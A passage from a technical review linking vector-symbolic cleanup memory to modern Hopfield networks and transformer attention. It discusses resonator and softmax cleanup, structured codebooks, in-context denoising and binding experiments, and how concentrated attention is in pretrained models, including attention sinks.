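| 6 | about 4 | 0.928 / 0.141 | 0.780 / 0.125 | 0.364 / 0.099 |

The softmax rule does much better than the original rule with four or six factors, but each cleanup then chooses among only eight or four vectors, respectively. With 71 entries and several products in the sum, the original rule does better. In those cases, the softmax network stopped after about 3.4 steps on average, usually at a wrong answer. These results are therefore weak evidence about cleanup against a codebook of thousands.

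The comparison also favors faster methods, because Yeung and colleagues limited the number of steps. They reasoned that a search that takes nearly as many steps as there are combinations is useless in practice. Their figures imply that the original rule ran for 8 to 10 steps on average in every case except the easiest, so the limit probably cut many runs short. More steps would not have made all of them succeed, since the original rule can get stuck in cycles. But *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) measured how many combinations an ordinary resonator with three factors can reliably search and found 10.9 × D^1.56 in D dimensions, or about 520,000 in 1,000 dimensions. The original rule can evidently handle far more than 5,000 combinations under better conditions.

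The advantage of the softmax is clearest for vectors of complex numbers with magnitude one, a version of Plate's scheme known as FHRR. The original rule, adapted to these vectors, almost never succeeded, while the softmax rule found a single product of six factors 99% of the time. In a separate test with three factors, accuracy and the number of steps both rose with β. Yeung and colleagues did not test a plain argmax, so it is unclear whether the soft start matters or any sharp selection would work as well.

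The softmax update does not always converge quickly either. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) uses the same kind of update to factor a target point for a robot arm into three vectors. The ordinary resonator converged, while the softmax version jumped from one solution to another. The target was only approximately a product of codebook vectors, so several combinations may have fitted it almost equally well.

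### Cleanup inside a larger pipeline

*HyperSpace* offers resonator and Hopfield cleanup in one pipeline. The test data were synthetic maps of 28 × 28 cells, with a travel cost for each cell. The system binds each cell's position vector to a cost vector, then adds all 784 pairs into one 8,096-dimensional trace. To read a cell, it unbinds the position, optionally cleans up the result against a codebook of cost vectors, and converts it to a number. The researchers compared no cleanup, resonator cleanup and Hopfield cleanup, using both Plate's vectors and FHRR, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

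Both cleanup methods reduced the reconstruction error and made the pipeline slower. In many configurations, comparing vectors and cleaning them up took most of the running time, which cancelled much of the advantage of FHRR's faster binding. The discussion covers the two methods together and does not identify either as more accurate. They require nearly the same amount of computation, since each compares the noisy vector with every codebook entry and the Hopfield step only adds a softmax over the scores.

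The trace in this test is very full, with about ten dimensions per pair, while Liu and colleagues needed about a hundred for perfect retrieval. But errors matter less on a smooth map, because a cleanup that returns a neighbouring cost is only slightly wrong.

HyperSpace's resonator step weights codebook vectors by raw similarity, which removes hardly any noise when the codebook is large. In the 10,000-symbol example, one such step would raise the cosine with the right filler only from 0.33 to about 0.35, because the thousands of vectors with small weights sum to roughly a multiple of the input, including its noise. With 100 symbols, the cosine would rise to about 0.75. A softmax with β = 10 raises it above 0.999 in both cases, so the benefit of a sharp nonlinearity depends heavily on codebook size.

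*Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* tests softmax cleanup at a much heavier load. Its system stores 272,115 facts, such as a person's nationality, in a single trace of 1,024 real numbers. Random vectors would not work at this load, but training adjusts the vectors for the 14,541 entities and 237 relations so that single facts can be retrieved. With β = 8, the system ranked the right answer first 15.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% without the cleanup. A softmax would not change which symbol ranks first if the codebook vectors were nearly perpendicular, so this gain must depend on similarities among the learned vectors or on training with the cleanup in place.

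On questions that chain two facts, the system was right only 0.017% of the time, even though it cleaned up the intermediate answer. Changing β from 1 to 50 made no difference. The paper attributes the low accuracy to interference in the trace, because the second facts in these chains are unusually hard to retrieve. When asked about those facts directly, the system got 7% right, compared with 27% for typical facts under the same scoring.

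This explains only part of the failure. When the intermediate answer was valid, accuracy on the whole chain was only 0.03%, more than 200 times lower than 7%. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which counted an intermediate answer as valid even if the final answer could not be reached from it. The experiment shows that choosing a better β cannot make up for an overloaded trace.

### The Hrrformer's softmax

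The Hrrformer also applies a softmax after unbinding, and its trace is even more crowded. In its image task, each head adds 1,024 key-value pairs into a 64-dimensional trace. For random vectors, the cosine between an unbound value and the correct one would be about 0.03, while unrelated vectors would have cosines of around ±0.125 by chance. The network also unbinds with the exact inverse, which Plate found to amplify noise. The network fails without the softmax, which is unsurprising given this much noise.

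In the published code, each position has its own query, which unbinds one noisy vector from the trace. The network compares this vector only with the value at the same position, which gives one cosine per position. A softmax across all the positions turns the cosines into weights, and each position outputs its own value multiplied by its weight. Because the network does not search all the values for the nearest one, the running time stays proportional to the length of the sequence. Comparing every unbound vector with every value would bring back the quadratic cost that the design is meant to avoid.

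The step therefore acts as a gate that strengthens some values and weakens others. The noise disappears because the network uses the noisy vector only to compute a cosine, then passes on the original value. Cosines are bounded, so with 1,024 positions, none can get more than 0.7% of the weight. Alam and colleagues report that adding a temperature made no meaningful difference, which would be odd if the softmax had to pick out a single match.

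The network still does well on benchmarks. On the Long Range Arena, a set of long-input tasks, it averaged 60.8% after 20 passes through the training data, compared with 54.4% for a standard transformer after 200. On a malware classification task, it reached 91.0% with inputs of 16,384 bytes, where the standard transformer ran out of memory. These results are good evidence that the network mixes information across a sequence efficiently, but weak evidence that softmax works as a cleanup memory.

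### The vector-symbolic Lisp and the cost of lookup

The Lisp of Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly needs a real cleanup memory that grows as the program runs. They name the modern Hopfield network as the only candidate because programs may use arbitrary functions, which they say requires exponential capacity. They infer that looking up one of d stored vectors would then take time proportional to log d, but elsewhere they say retrieval takes constant time. The drawback they describe is that storing a vector requires gradient descent and a backup copy of everything stored so far.

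This doesn't match the network of Ramsauer and colleagues, which stores each pattern as a column of a matrix. Adding a pattern requires no training, and a lookup takes as many comparisons as it does with the table, plus a softmax. The logarithm probably comes from the capacity theorems, which allow the dimension to grow only as log d. Shorter vectors reduce the computation per comparison, but a lookup still takes d comparisons.

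Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly may have meant another design, in which gradient descent adjusts a fixed number of rows to hold a larger number of patterns. Its lookup time would indeed be constant. But the capacity theorems assume that each pattern has its own column, so they don't apply to such a memory.

They also describe the network at β = 0 as a linear memory, although it then returns the mean of the stored vectors for any query. At a high β, the network would give their Lisp practically the same answers as the table, with slightly more computation.

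The follow-up, *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025), made arithmetic faster by avoiding retrieval. In the first version, the number 5 was an empty list nested five deep, and adding two numbers meant unwrapping one of them a level at a time, with a memory lookup for each level. The new version represents an integer by its remainders. With the divisors 3, 5 and 7, for instance, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3), and every number from 0 to 104 has a different code. Each divisor has its own vector of complex numbers, chosen so that multiplying the vectors for two integers entry by entry gives the vector for their sum. Apart from removing and restoring a tag that marks the vector as an integer, addition takes one such multiplication and no lookup.

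The new Lisp uses a resonator network to turn these vectors back into integers, and a general cleanup memory for everything else. The paper does not specify this cleanup memory, and the system does not use a modern Hopfield network.

### A structured codebook without a softmax

Liu and colleagues reduce the lookup cost itself. They replace the random codebook with the rows of an n × n matrix built by repeated doubling. Starting from H = [1], each step turns H into a matrix twice as wide and twice as high:

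| | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | H cos θ | H sin θ |
| Lower half | H sin θ | −H cos θ |

Each doubling has its own angle θ. The rows are exactly perpendicular, and their repeated structure reduces the work needed to compute the scores. If a and b are the two halves of the noisy vector, the upper half of the scores is H(a cos θ + b sin θ) and the lower half is H(a sin θ − b cos θ). This splits one problem of size n into two of size n/2, each of which can be split the same way. Each of the log₂ n levels takes 3n operations, so computing all the scores for n = 1,024 takes about 31,000 operations instead of the million multiplications needed for a direct comparison. Both methods find the same highest score. The system does not need to store the codebook, since it can rebuild any row from the ten angles.

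In tests with up to 32,768 dimensions, the method was considerably faster than direct multiplication above 1,024 dimensions. Its capacity for bound pairs stayed within a factor of two of that of random codebooks. A simpler matrix of +1s and −1s, which allows the same fast search, held far fewer pairs. The method's continuous angles seem to make the retrieval noise behave more like that of random vectors.

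Another simulation tested overwriting by replacing one pair in the trace at each of 30 steps. Retrieval stayed fairly stable with the structured codebook but declined quickly when the cleanup only rounded each entry to the nearest allowed value. Overwriting without cleanup was largely ineffective.

The codebook can't have more vectors than dimensions, so it can't store exponentially many patterns. Storing 10,000 symbols would take 16,384 dimensions, but a lookup would need only about 700,000 operations, compared with 10 million multiplications for a random codebook in 1,024 dimensions. The longer vectors would also hold many more pairs. The fixed list is a more serious restriction, because a program that creates new sublists as it runs, like the Lisp, can't add them to the codebook.

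The argmax also prevents training by gradient descent, because a small change in the noisy vector usually leaves the output unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing it with soft attention over all the rows and computing the gradients with a similarly fast method. Most of the computation goes into the scores, so a softmax would add little, and it would let a network learn the vectors that feed into the cleanup.

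## Small models trained to denoise or to bind

In the simulations above, researchers chose β and where to apply cleanup, whereas in a trained network gradient descent determines both. Training a small model on a task that calls for cleanup can show what attention learns to do. For the simplest of these tasks, a formula gives the best possible answer in advance.

### The best estimate of a noisy vector

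Suppose a query u is one of N stored vectors plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each component. The stored vectors are equally likely and have equal lengths. By Bayes' rule, the probability that u came from xᵢ is proportional to the density of the noise that would turn xᵢ into u:

P(i | u) ∝ exp(−‖u − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The squared distance expands to ‖u‖² − 2u·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The first term is the same for every i, and so is the last, because the lengths are equal. Both cancel when we scale the probabilities to add up to one, which leaves

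P(i | u) = exp(u·xᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(u·xⱼ/σ²)

This is a softmax over dot products with β = 1/σ².

It remains to choose one vector to return. Let m = Σᵢ P(i | u) xᵢ be the average of the stored vectors, weighted by these probabilities. For any estimate f, the expected squared error is a constant plus ‖m − f‖², so the best choice is m itself. In matrix form,

m = X softmax(Xᵀu/σ²)

which is one update of the network of Ramsauer and colleagues. The derivation needs no energy function, and it gives β a meaning, namely the inverse of the noise variance. If the stored vectors differ in length or frequency, each score needs a correction (minus ‖xᵢ‖²/2σ², plus the logarithm of the item's frequency), which a plain dot product leaves out.

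The result depends on measuring error by squared distance. Suppose two perpendicular stored vectors of length one have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their weighted average has an expected squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.8 for the argmax, which returns the likelier vector. But if the aim is to name the symbol, the argmax is the better rule, because it is exactly right 60% of the time and the average is never a valid symbol.

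### Blend or snap after unbinding

Unbinding one item from a trace of K pairs leaves noise with a squared length of about K, spread over d components. The variance per component is therefore K/d, and the best β for codebook vectors of length one is about d/K. For eight pairs in 1,024 dimensions, this gives the β of 128 mentioned in the previous section.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) show in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* that the same ratio determines accuracy in many VSAs. The right symbol's score is √(d/K) standard deviations above the average wrong symbol's score, whether the vectors have Gaussian, two-valued or complex entries. The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, and the actual noise is close to Gaussian because each score is a sum of many small independent terms.

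At the best β, the right filler gets more weight than the N wrong ones combined when d/K > 2 ln N, which is essentially the condition for a successful lookup given in the section on capacity. The next table covers 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 symbols, for which this threshold is about 55 pairs. The last column uses the accuracy formula of Frady and colleagues.

| Pairs in the trace | Best β | Typical weight on the right filler | Chance that the argmax is right |
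|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 32 | 32 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 16 | about 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 8 | below 0.01 | 0.16 |

With up to about 32 pairs, the best estimate is nearly always a single symbol, although occasionally the wrong one. At 64 pairs it is usually a blend of symbols, and the right filler's weight varies widely between traces, because a change of one standard deviation in its score moves the weight from 0.4 to about 0.01 or 0.97. At 128 pairs, the contents can no longer be identified from the trace.

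A blend can still be useful inside a nested structure. Unbinding is linear, so unbinding a blend of two candidate sublists gives the same blend of their contents, and the choice between them can wait for later evidence.

For vectors whose entries have variance one, the transformer's scaling is equivalent to a β of √d here. That value is best for a trace of √d pairs, or eight pairs if keys have 64 entries. With keys this short, though, the best estimate snaps to a single candidate only if there are fewer than about 55 to choose from.

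### In-context denoising

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) tested whether training finds the formula. Each prompt consists of 500 clean vectors from some distribution, followed by another from the same distribution with Gaussian noise added. The model has to output the clean version of that last vector. The distribution changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to use the context as its codebook instead of memorising one.

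They used three families of distributions, all in 16 dimensions:

- **Subspaces.** The vectors are Gaussian within a random eight-dimensional subspace. The best estimate projects the query onto the subspace and shrinks it by a constant factor.
- **Spheres.** The vectors lie on a randomly oriented sphere of radius one. The best estimate again projects the query, but the amount of shrinking depends on how long the projection is.
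- **Clusters.** The vectors form eight tight clusters with centres on the unit sphere. The best estimate is close to a softmax average of the centres.

The clusters are the closest match to VSA cleanup. Their centres act as a codebook of eight symbols, although the context contains about 60 slightly different copies of each.

Smart and colleagues prove that if all the clean vectors in a prompt have the same length, the softmax average of the context with β = 1/σ² converges to the best estimate as the context grows. This assumption is fairly natural because many transformers normalise vectors before attention.

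Their model is a single attention head,

x̂ = P X softmax(XᵀM u)

where X holds the context vectors and u is the noisy query. M combines the query and key matrices, and P combines the value and output matrices. Training sets all the entries of both. The model has no feed-forward layer and no residual connection, and a mask keeps the noisy vector out of the average.

After training on 800 prompts from random starting weights, both matrices were close to multiples of the identity, P ≈ αI and M ≈ βI, and the error was close to the best possible. In the cluster task, α was about 1 and β about 5.1. In theory, a noise variance of 0.1 gives a β of 10, or 8.3 after allowing for the width of the clusters. The learned and theoretical weights give nearly the same error because both lie along a broad valley in the error surface.

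In the subspace task, the head learned a very small β (0.19) and a larger α (1.6). Their product, 0.31, is close to the theoretical value of one third. The softmax is nearly linear at such a low β, and a head without a softmax did equally well. Performance on this task depends on finding the subspace, and picking out individual vectors would not help.

In the cluster task, the trained head does filler cleanup, since its keys and values are the same vectors up to a scale factor. They could have diverged during training, but the task rewarded keeping them the same. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a Hopfield cleanup step. However, the model is given the noisy vector as the query, so it never has to unbind anything.

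### Why one step can beat convergence

The trained head computes one step of gradient descent on a log-sum-exp energy, with the context vectors as stored patterns and the query as the starting state. The step size is chosen so that the old state cancels, as in Krotov and Hopfield's formula when Δt equals τ_f. Smart and colleagues note that for other learned matrices, the update is a gradient step only if P and M satisfy a symmetry condition. Multiples of the identity satisfy it, but the matrices in ordinary heads may not.

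Repeating the update, as a Hopfield network does, can increase the expected error. One example is Hopfield's mixture of 0.6 x₁ and 0.4 x₂ from the section on energies, with a noise variance of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. The first update gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, which are the correct probabilities given the query. The second update treats the result as a new observation with the same noise variance and raises the first weight to 0.9995, although there is no new evidence. The expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

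With more noise, iteration can remove all information about the query. At β = 1, every query converges to the average of the two patterns. Smart and colleagues show a similar case with 20 context points on a circle and a noise variance of 10, where repeated steps move the state to a minimum far from the target.

The sphere task provides another reason to average stored vectors, unrelated to overconfidence. The clean target is a point on the sphere that is not in the context, so an average of the nearby stored vectors is a better guess than any one of them.

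This second reason doesn't apply to a VSA, whose codebook contains the right filler. The first applies only when the trace is nearly full. With eight pairs in 1,024 dimensions, the first update lands almost exactly on the right filler, and more updates would change nothing. The experiment therefore explains well why a single attention step can be enough, but the advantage it shows for blending comes mostly from conditions in which a VSA's cleanup would fail anyway.

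### When the stored vectors are noisy too

Assuming clean context vectors is optimistic for a transformer, because its keys come from residual stream vectors that are themselves superpositions. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to contexts in which every vector has noise of variance σ². The model must estimate the clean distribution from noisy samples before it can denoise any one of them, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes.

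Their procedure has two stages. In the first, every vector moves a small fraction η of the way towards a weighted average of all the vectors, and the process repeats over many layers:

zᵢ ← (1 − η) zᵢ + η Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ, with aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−½β‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

This stage refines the stored patterns. Nearer neighbours get larger weights, so the vectors move towards regions where many others lie. For vectors of equal length, the weights are the softmax of β times the dot products, as in ordinary attention.

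In the second stage, a skip connection brings back the original noisy vector, which serves as the query against the refined patterns, with the inverse temperature set to 1/σ². The original vector still contains the evidence about which item it came from. Its refined version would be a poor query because its position already reflects its neighbours and its remaining noise no longer has variance σ².

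The theory also gives the number of layers to use. For a Gaussian cloud and a large β, each layer lowers the variance by about 2η/β, so removing the noise takes about βσ²/2η layers. With β = 20, a noise variance of 0.5 and η = 0.025, that is 200 layers. Using many more layers makes the vectors collapse into clusters and can worsen the estimates. In the first stage, vectors clump together prematurely if β is too large, and each one moves towards the average of all the vectors if β is too small. The second stage makes the final error much less sensitive to the choice of β.

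In simulations with two Gaussian clusters in the plane, the error approached the lowest possible value as depth and context grew, with contexts of up to 5,000 vectors. Depth helped most when noise made it unclear which cluster a vector belonged to. Smart and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the posterior mean for Gaussian distributions, but only if the number of vectors goes to infinity first and β afterwards. The theorem doesn't give the number of vectors a finite model would need.

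They set the weights by hand and acknowledge that they have not shown trained transformers to work this way. The architecture also has only one head, the same weights at every layer and no feed-forward layers.

The proposal fits VSA cleanup only in part, because refinement works by averaging, so each vector needs many neighbours that are noisy copies of the same or similar items. Heuristically, the number of vectors times their typical density must be much larger than β^(d/2). This condition is easy to meet in two dimensions and very hard to meet in 64 unless the vectors cluster tightly. A symbol that occurs only once in a text has no copies to average with, so something other than the context would have to supply the clean version.

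### Learning abstract roles

Binding differs from denoising because the model must first work out which item goes with which role. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on short sequences of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt gives one complete example of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and the first two tokens of a second example. After "cup tree tree" and "lamp road", for instance, the right answer is "road". The tokens change in every prompt, so the model has to recognise the pattern.

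The models were the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers. In an early layer, three attention heads attended from the third token to the earlier matching token. Their outputs were similar for all prompts with the same rule, regardless of the tokens, so they represented the abstract role "A" or "B". Later layers used this role to select between the two tokens of the incomplete example.

To test whether the model relied on the role, Li and Webb swapped it. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts. Then, on a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average at every layer, leaving the tokens unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the other rule requires.

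| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The second row is the most informative. The models trained on only 200 examples failed on new prompts, so it is unsurprising that they lacked a usable role. But the models trained with tokens tied to roles all scored near the ceiling on ordinary test prompts. Those with fully tied tokens had learned which tokens usually play which role, and with a vocabulary of 100 they failed when the test reversed the assignments.

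Low diversity sometimes only delayed the change. Li and Webb measured these flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, much longer training raised the flip rate sharply. A tiny two-layer model with a vocabulary of 50 never went through the statistical phase, and its flip rate was already 96% when accuracy converged.

### Two stages of heads in the binding task

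A second task is closer to a VSA's roles and fillers. The prompt lists two entities with their attributes and then repeats one entity, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the model has to answer "tall". The model could solve this by giving each pair an abstract identifier, a mechanism that other researchers had found in pretrained language models. It would then find the queried entity's identifier and the attribute with the same identifier.

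Li and Webb looked for each step by copying a head's output at the last position from one prompt into another. For the first step, the two prompts contain the same pairs in opposite order, so both have the same correct answer. If a head carries the identifier, copying its output makes the model retrieve from the wrong slot and name the other entity's attribute. This effect came almost entirely from two heads in the first layer, whose outputs varied with the slot of the queried pair and hardly at all with the tokens.

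In the second step, the prompts keep the entities in place but swap the attributes. A head that carries the attribute itself now transfers the answer from the first prompt. These heads were spread over the third to seventh layers, with the strongest in the sixth. Their outputs reflected both the slot and the token.

Swapping the average vectors for the two identifiers at the last position made the model name the other attribute 100% of the time when tokens could serve as either entity or attribute. The rate fell to 44% when each token served only one of these roles in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies.

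Both steps are heteroassociative. The first takes an entity and returns an identifier, and the second takes an identifier and returns an attribute. Together they perform unbinding, but neither result shows a noisy attribute being compared with a list of clean ones. The first layer receives only token and position embeddings, so the identifier there is probably little more than a record of where the entity appeared. Each attribute also has its own position in the context, so the model never has to extract it from a trace that combines several attributes.

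### Binding without attention

Li and Webb then changed the architecture. One variant uses a single matrix to produce queries, keys and values, which makes each head autoassociative, like a Hopfield network. Another replaces the dot product with a small neural network that scores each query-key pair. This moves away from Hopfield retrieval, whose log-sum-exp energy depends on dot products. On the ABA/ABB task, the flip rate was 100% for the first variant and about 90% for the second, which varied more between runs.

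They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network without attention, which receives all the token vectors joined end to end. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs on the ABA/ABB task, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. A deeper version also reached a 100% flip rate on the binding task. They did not test shared matrices on that task.

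The transformer and the perceptron may reach the same flip rate through different mechanisms. In the transformer, the swap changes the vector at one position. The perceptron has no separate positions after its input, so the swap changes its entire hidden state, including the part that produces the answer. The test shows that an abstract variable controls the perceptron's output, but not how the perceptron computes or uses that variable, which Li and Webb leave open.

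Earlier work makes the result less surprising. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, also used synthetic tasks and found that multilayer perceptrons learn from examples in the prompt about as well as transformers given the same amount of computation, and do better on some tests of relational reasoning.

### What attention's form contributes

Li and Webb's perceptron has no attention, yet it can bind two pairs in fixed positions. Binding therefore does not require the Hopfield form of attention, at least in that setting.

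A weaker claim is that attention makes binding easier when there are many pairs. A perceptron has separate weights for each position, so it must learn each comparison between the query and an earlier entity separately, whereas an attention head applies the same comparison at every position. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared architectures on a task with 16 pairs, where the model sees a cue and must return its target from 256 possibilities. A small transformer reached 100% accuracy after 12 passes through the training data. Mamba, a recurrent model that updates a fixed-size state, reached 97.8% after 30 passes, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance (0.5%).

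Agarwal and colleagues also report that a multilayer perceptron stayed at chance, but this is weak evidence. They give no score, and they describe its input inconsistently. In one place it receives the entire context, and in another it processes each position independently, which would make the task impossible.

The gap between the transformer and Mamba may also partly reflect tuning. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that recurrent models succeed at recall tasks only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons could easily have missed. With careful tuning, one layer of Mamba solved a recall task that one layer of attention could not. Two layers of attention solved it, and so did one layer with a simple convolution added.

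This failure of a single attention layer is the most direct evidence that the Hopfield step does not perform binding. In "Bob tall", the entity and the attribute are at different positions. A head that matches "Bob" with its earlier occurrence retrieves the value at that position, but the attribute is one position later. Because Hopfield retrieval works on existing key-value pairs, an earlier step, such as a convolution or another attention layer, must first put information about both into the same pair.

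The denoising and binding experiments therefore test different parts of the proposal. The one-layer denoiser cleans up a vector without having to unbind it, while Li and Webb's models bind clean tokens that remain separate in the context. A model would need both cleanup and binding if it had to store several pairs in one vector, unbind one of them and pass the result to a further operation. Replacing that model's softmax with a linear or hard selection would show how much the Hopfield form contributes.

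## Attention patterns in pretrained models

Large language models learn from ordinary text, not from tasks designed to require cleanup or binding. Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect about what their heads do. A head that works as a cleanup memory should put nearly all its weight on one token, while an averaging head spreads it over many. Two early studies used attention weights to look for memory-like behaviour in models that are now long out of date. Engineers have since measured how concentrated the weights are in current models, mostly to find out which tokens a model can skip.

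### Four classes of BERT heads

Ramsauer and colleagues analysed BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words, whose tokens attend to the text on both sides. For each token in each head, they counted the fewest attention weights that total at least 0.90. They interpreted this count as the size of the head's metastable state and sorted the heads by the median count relative to the sequence length N.

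| Median count | With N = 512 | Interpretation | Where common in BERT's 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above N/2 | More than 256 | Very large metastable state or average of everything | Layer 1 |
| N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Layers 3 to 5 |
| N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Layers 10 to 12 |
| At most N/32 | 16 or fewer | Small metastable state or a single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

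Most BERT heads blend groups of tokens, whereas a cleanup memory returns a single stored pattern. Heads with attention narrow enough to resemble a cleanup memory are common only in the middle layers, and even this class includes heads that average over as many as 16 tokens.

Describing a head in Hopfield terms also implies more than the count can show, because a network reaches a metastable state by repeating its update, while the count comes from a single update. For Hopfield's mixture of two patterns, the first update at β = 10 gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The count is two, which suggests a blend, but further updates would lead to a single pattern. The count is best read as a measure of how widely a head averages in one step.

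### Replacing heads and watching them learn

Ramsauer and colleagues also tested whether BERT needs its attention heads to weight tokens differently. They set β to zero in one layer at a time, which gave every token in that layer the same weight, and measured perplexity on about 500 sequences. Perplexity barely changed when they did this in the first layer. It rose most for the last layers, where many heads average over a medium number of tokens, and less for the middle layers, which contain the heads that concentrate on the fewest tokens.

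They then trained a small BERT whose first-layer heads had no queries or keys. Each position instead weighted the other positions by a bell-shaped curve with a learned centre and width. Such a head can't be an associative memory, because it doesn't compare anything, yet the model performed about as well as before. In a full-size BERT, a head of this kind would need about 1/96 as many parameters to produce its weights.

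In the small model, the heads averaged over nearly all tokens for about the first 9,000 updates. The loss then dropped sharply, and at the same time most heads switched to averaging over large or small groups of tokens and hardly changed afterwards. Only the heads in the last layers kept learning, moving towards medium-sized groups.

Concentrated heads may stop changing simply because the softmax no longer passes on a useful gradient. If two keys have weights p and 1 − p, a small change in their scores changes the weights in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.0099 when one key has 99% of the weight. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that the early switch to small groups may be an artefact, and perhaps a harmful one. A concentrated head therefore doesn't prove that the task rewarded concentration.

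### The β of trained heads

Bricken and Pehlevan compared trained attention heads with sparse distributed memory, from which they had derived the softmax. The best reading radius for such a memory depends on its purpose. With 64-bit addresses and up to 1,024 patterns, the memory stores the most patterns at a radius of 5 bits, gives the clearest signal for a clean query at 11 bits, and tolerates the most query noise at 15 bits. A smaller radius corresponds to a higher β, with 5 bits corresponding to 35.5.

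The most direct data came from translation models that scale queries and keys to length one and learn a separate β for each head. The learned values were between 10 and 25, well below 35.5 and closer to the values for the two larger radii. GPT-2 doesn't scale its queries and keys, so Bricken and Pehlevan estimated an effective β for two sizes of the model from each head's largest score across eight texts. The estimates ranged from 3 to 71, and almost all were between 3 and 12. These are lower bounds, since the texts may not have contained a perfect match for any query. Across the layers, the effective β started high, dipped, peaked in the middle and fell again, much as in BERT except for the first layer.

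To estimate roughly what these numbers imply for retrieval, suppose a head has 1,000 random keys with 64 entries each, all scaled to length one.

| β | Weight on the right key, exact query | Weight on the right key, query with a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 91% | 6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 67% |

With the learned values, some heads could therefore pick out a noisy match, while others would mostly average. The comparison is a weak test of the theory because the three reference values are far apart and assume random patterns, so a wide range of learned values would have counted as agreement.

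### Concentration in current models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, applied the same 90% count to Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters and far longer contexts. They report three heads in detail:

| Head | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

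Under the BERT thresholds, the layer 43 head is in the smallest class at every length and the layer 24 head is in the "large" class. Heads in models other than Qwen3 also differ this much. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *SPARTA* that the median count varied by three orders of magnitude across the heads of BitCPM-3B, a small model whose weights are mostly limited to −1, 0 and 1. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes heads whose entropy stays below about 0.00001 for every query, so a single token gets all but about a millionth of the attention weight.

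BERT's pattern across layers doesn't fully hold in other models. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counted how many of 4,000 tokens account for 75% of the last token's attention, and found that the number was small in general and smallest in the deeper layers, not the middle ones. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that entropy varied across layers and heads in nearly the same way in two sizes of Qwen3 but differently in a small Llama model, so the pattern may depend on the architecture.

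Longer contexts affect heads differently. With a fixed β, the weight on the right key should in theory fall as the number of competing keys grows. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a retrieving head has to keep its effective number of tokens constant as the context grows, while an aggregating head has to let it grow in proportion. The layer 43 head behaves like a retrieving head. The layer 24 head is closer to an aggregating head, since its effective number of tokens rises 2.9-fold while the context grows fourfold.

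Even so, the layer 24 head's share of the context falls from about 42% to 30%. A head can become sparser as a percentage while it attends to more tokens. *FlexPrefill* (2025) measured higher sparsity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 256,000 tokens than at 64,000, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model's heads attended to fewer tokens. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had more concentrated attention at every length tested, so BERT's broad averages may partly reflect its short training sequences.

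### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, so much of this concentration doesn't come from finding a match. Researchers call a token an attention sink if its weight is out of proportion to the information it contributes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. In older models such as BERT, the sinks are the markers that open a text and separate its sentences. The 90% count doesn't distinguish a sink from a match, so some of BERT's most concentrated heads may have been attending to these markers.

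Sinks vary in strength between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing the heads with the strongest sinks had little effect on the score, especially in deeper layers.

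*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink as a gate. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so weight on it adds almost nothing to the output. If a₀ is that weight, the head returns (1 − a₀) times the average it would have computed from the other tokens alone. The factor works out to

1 − a₀ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₀ − L))

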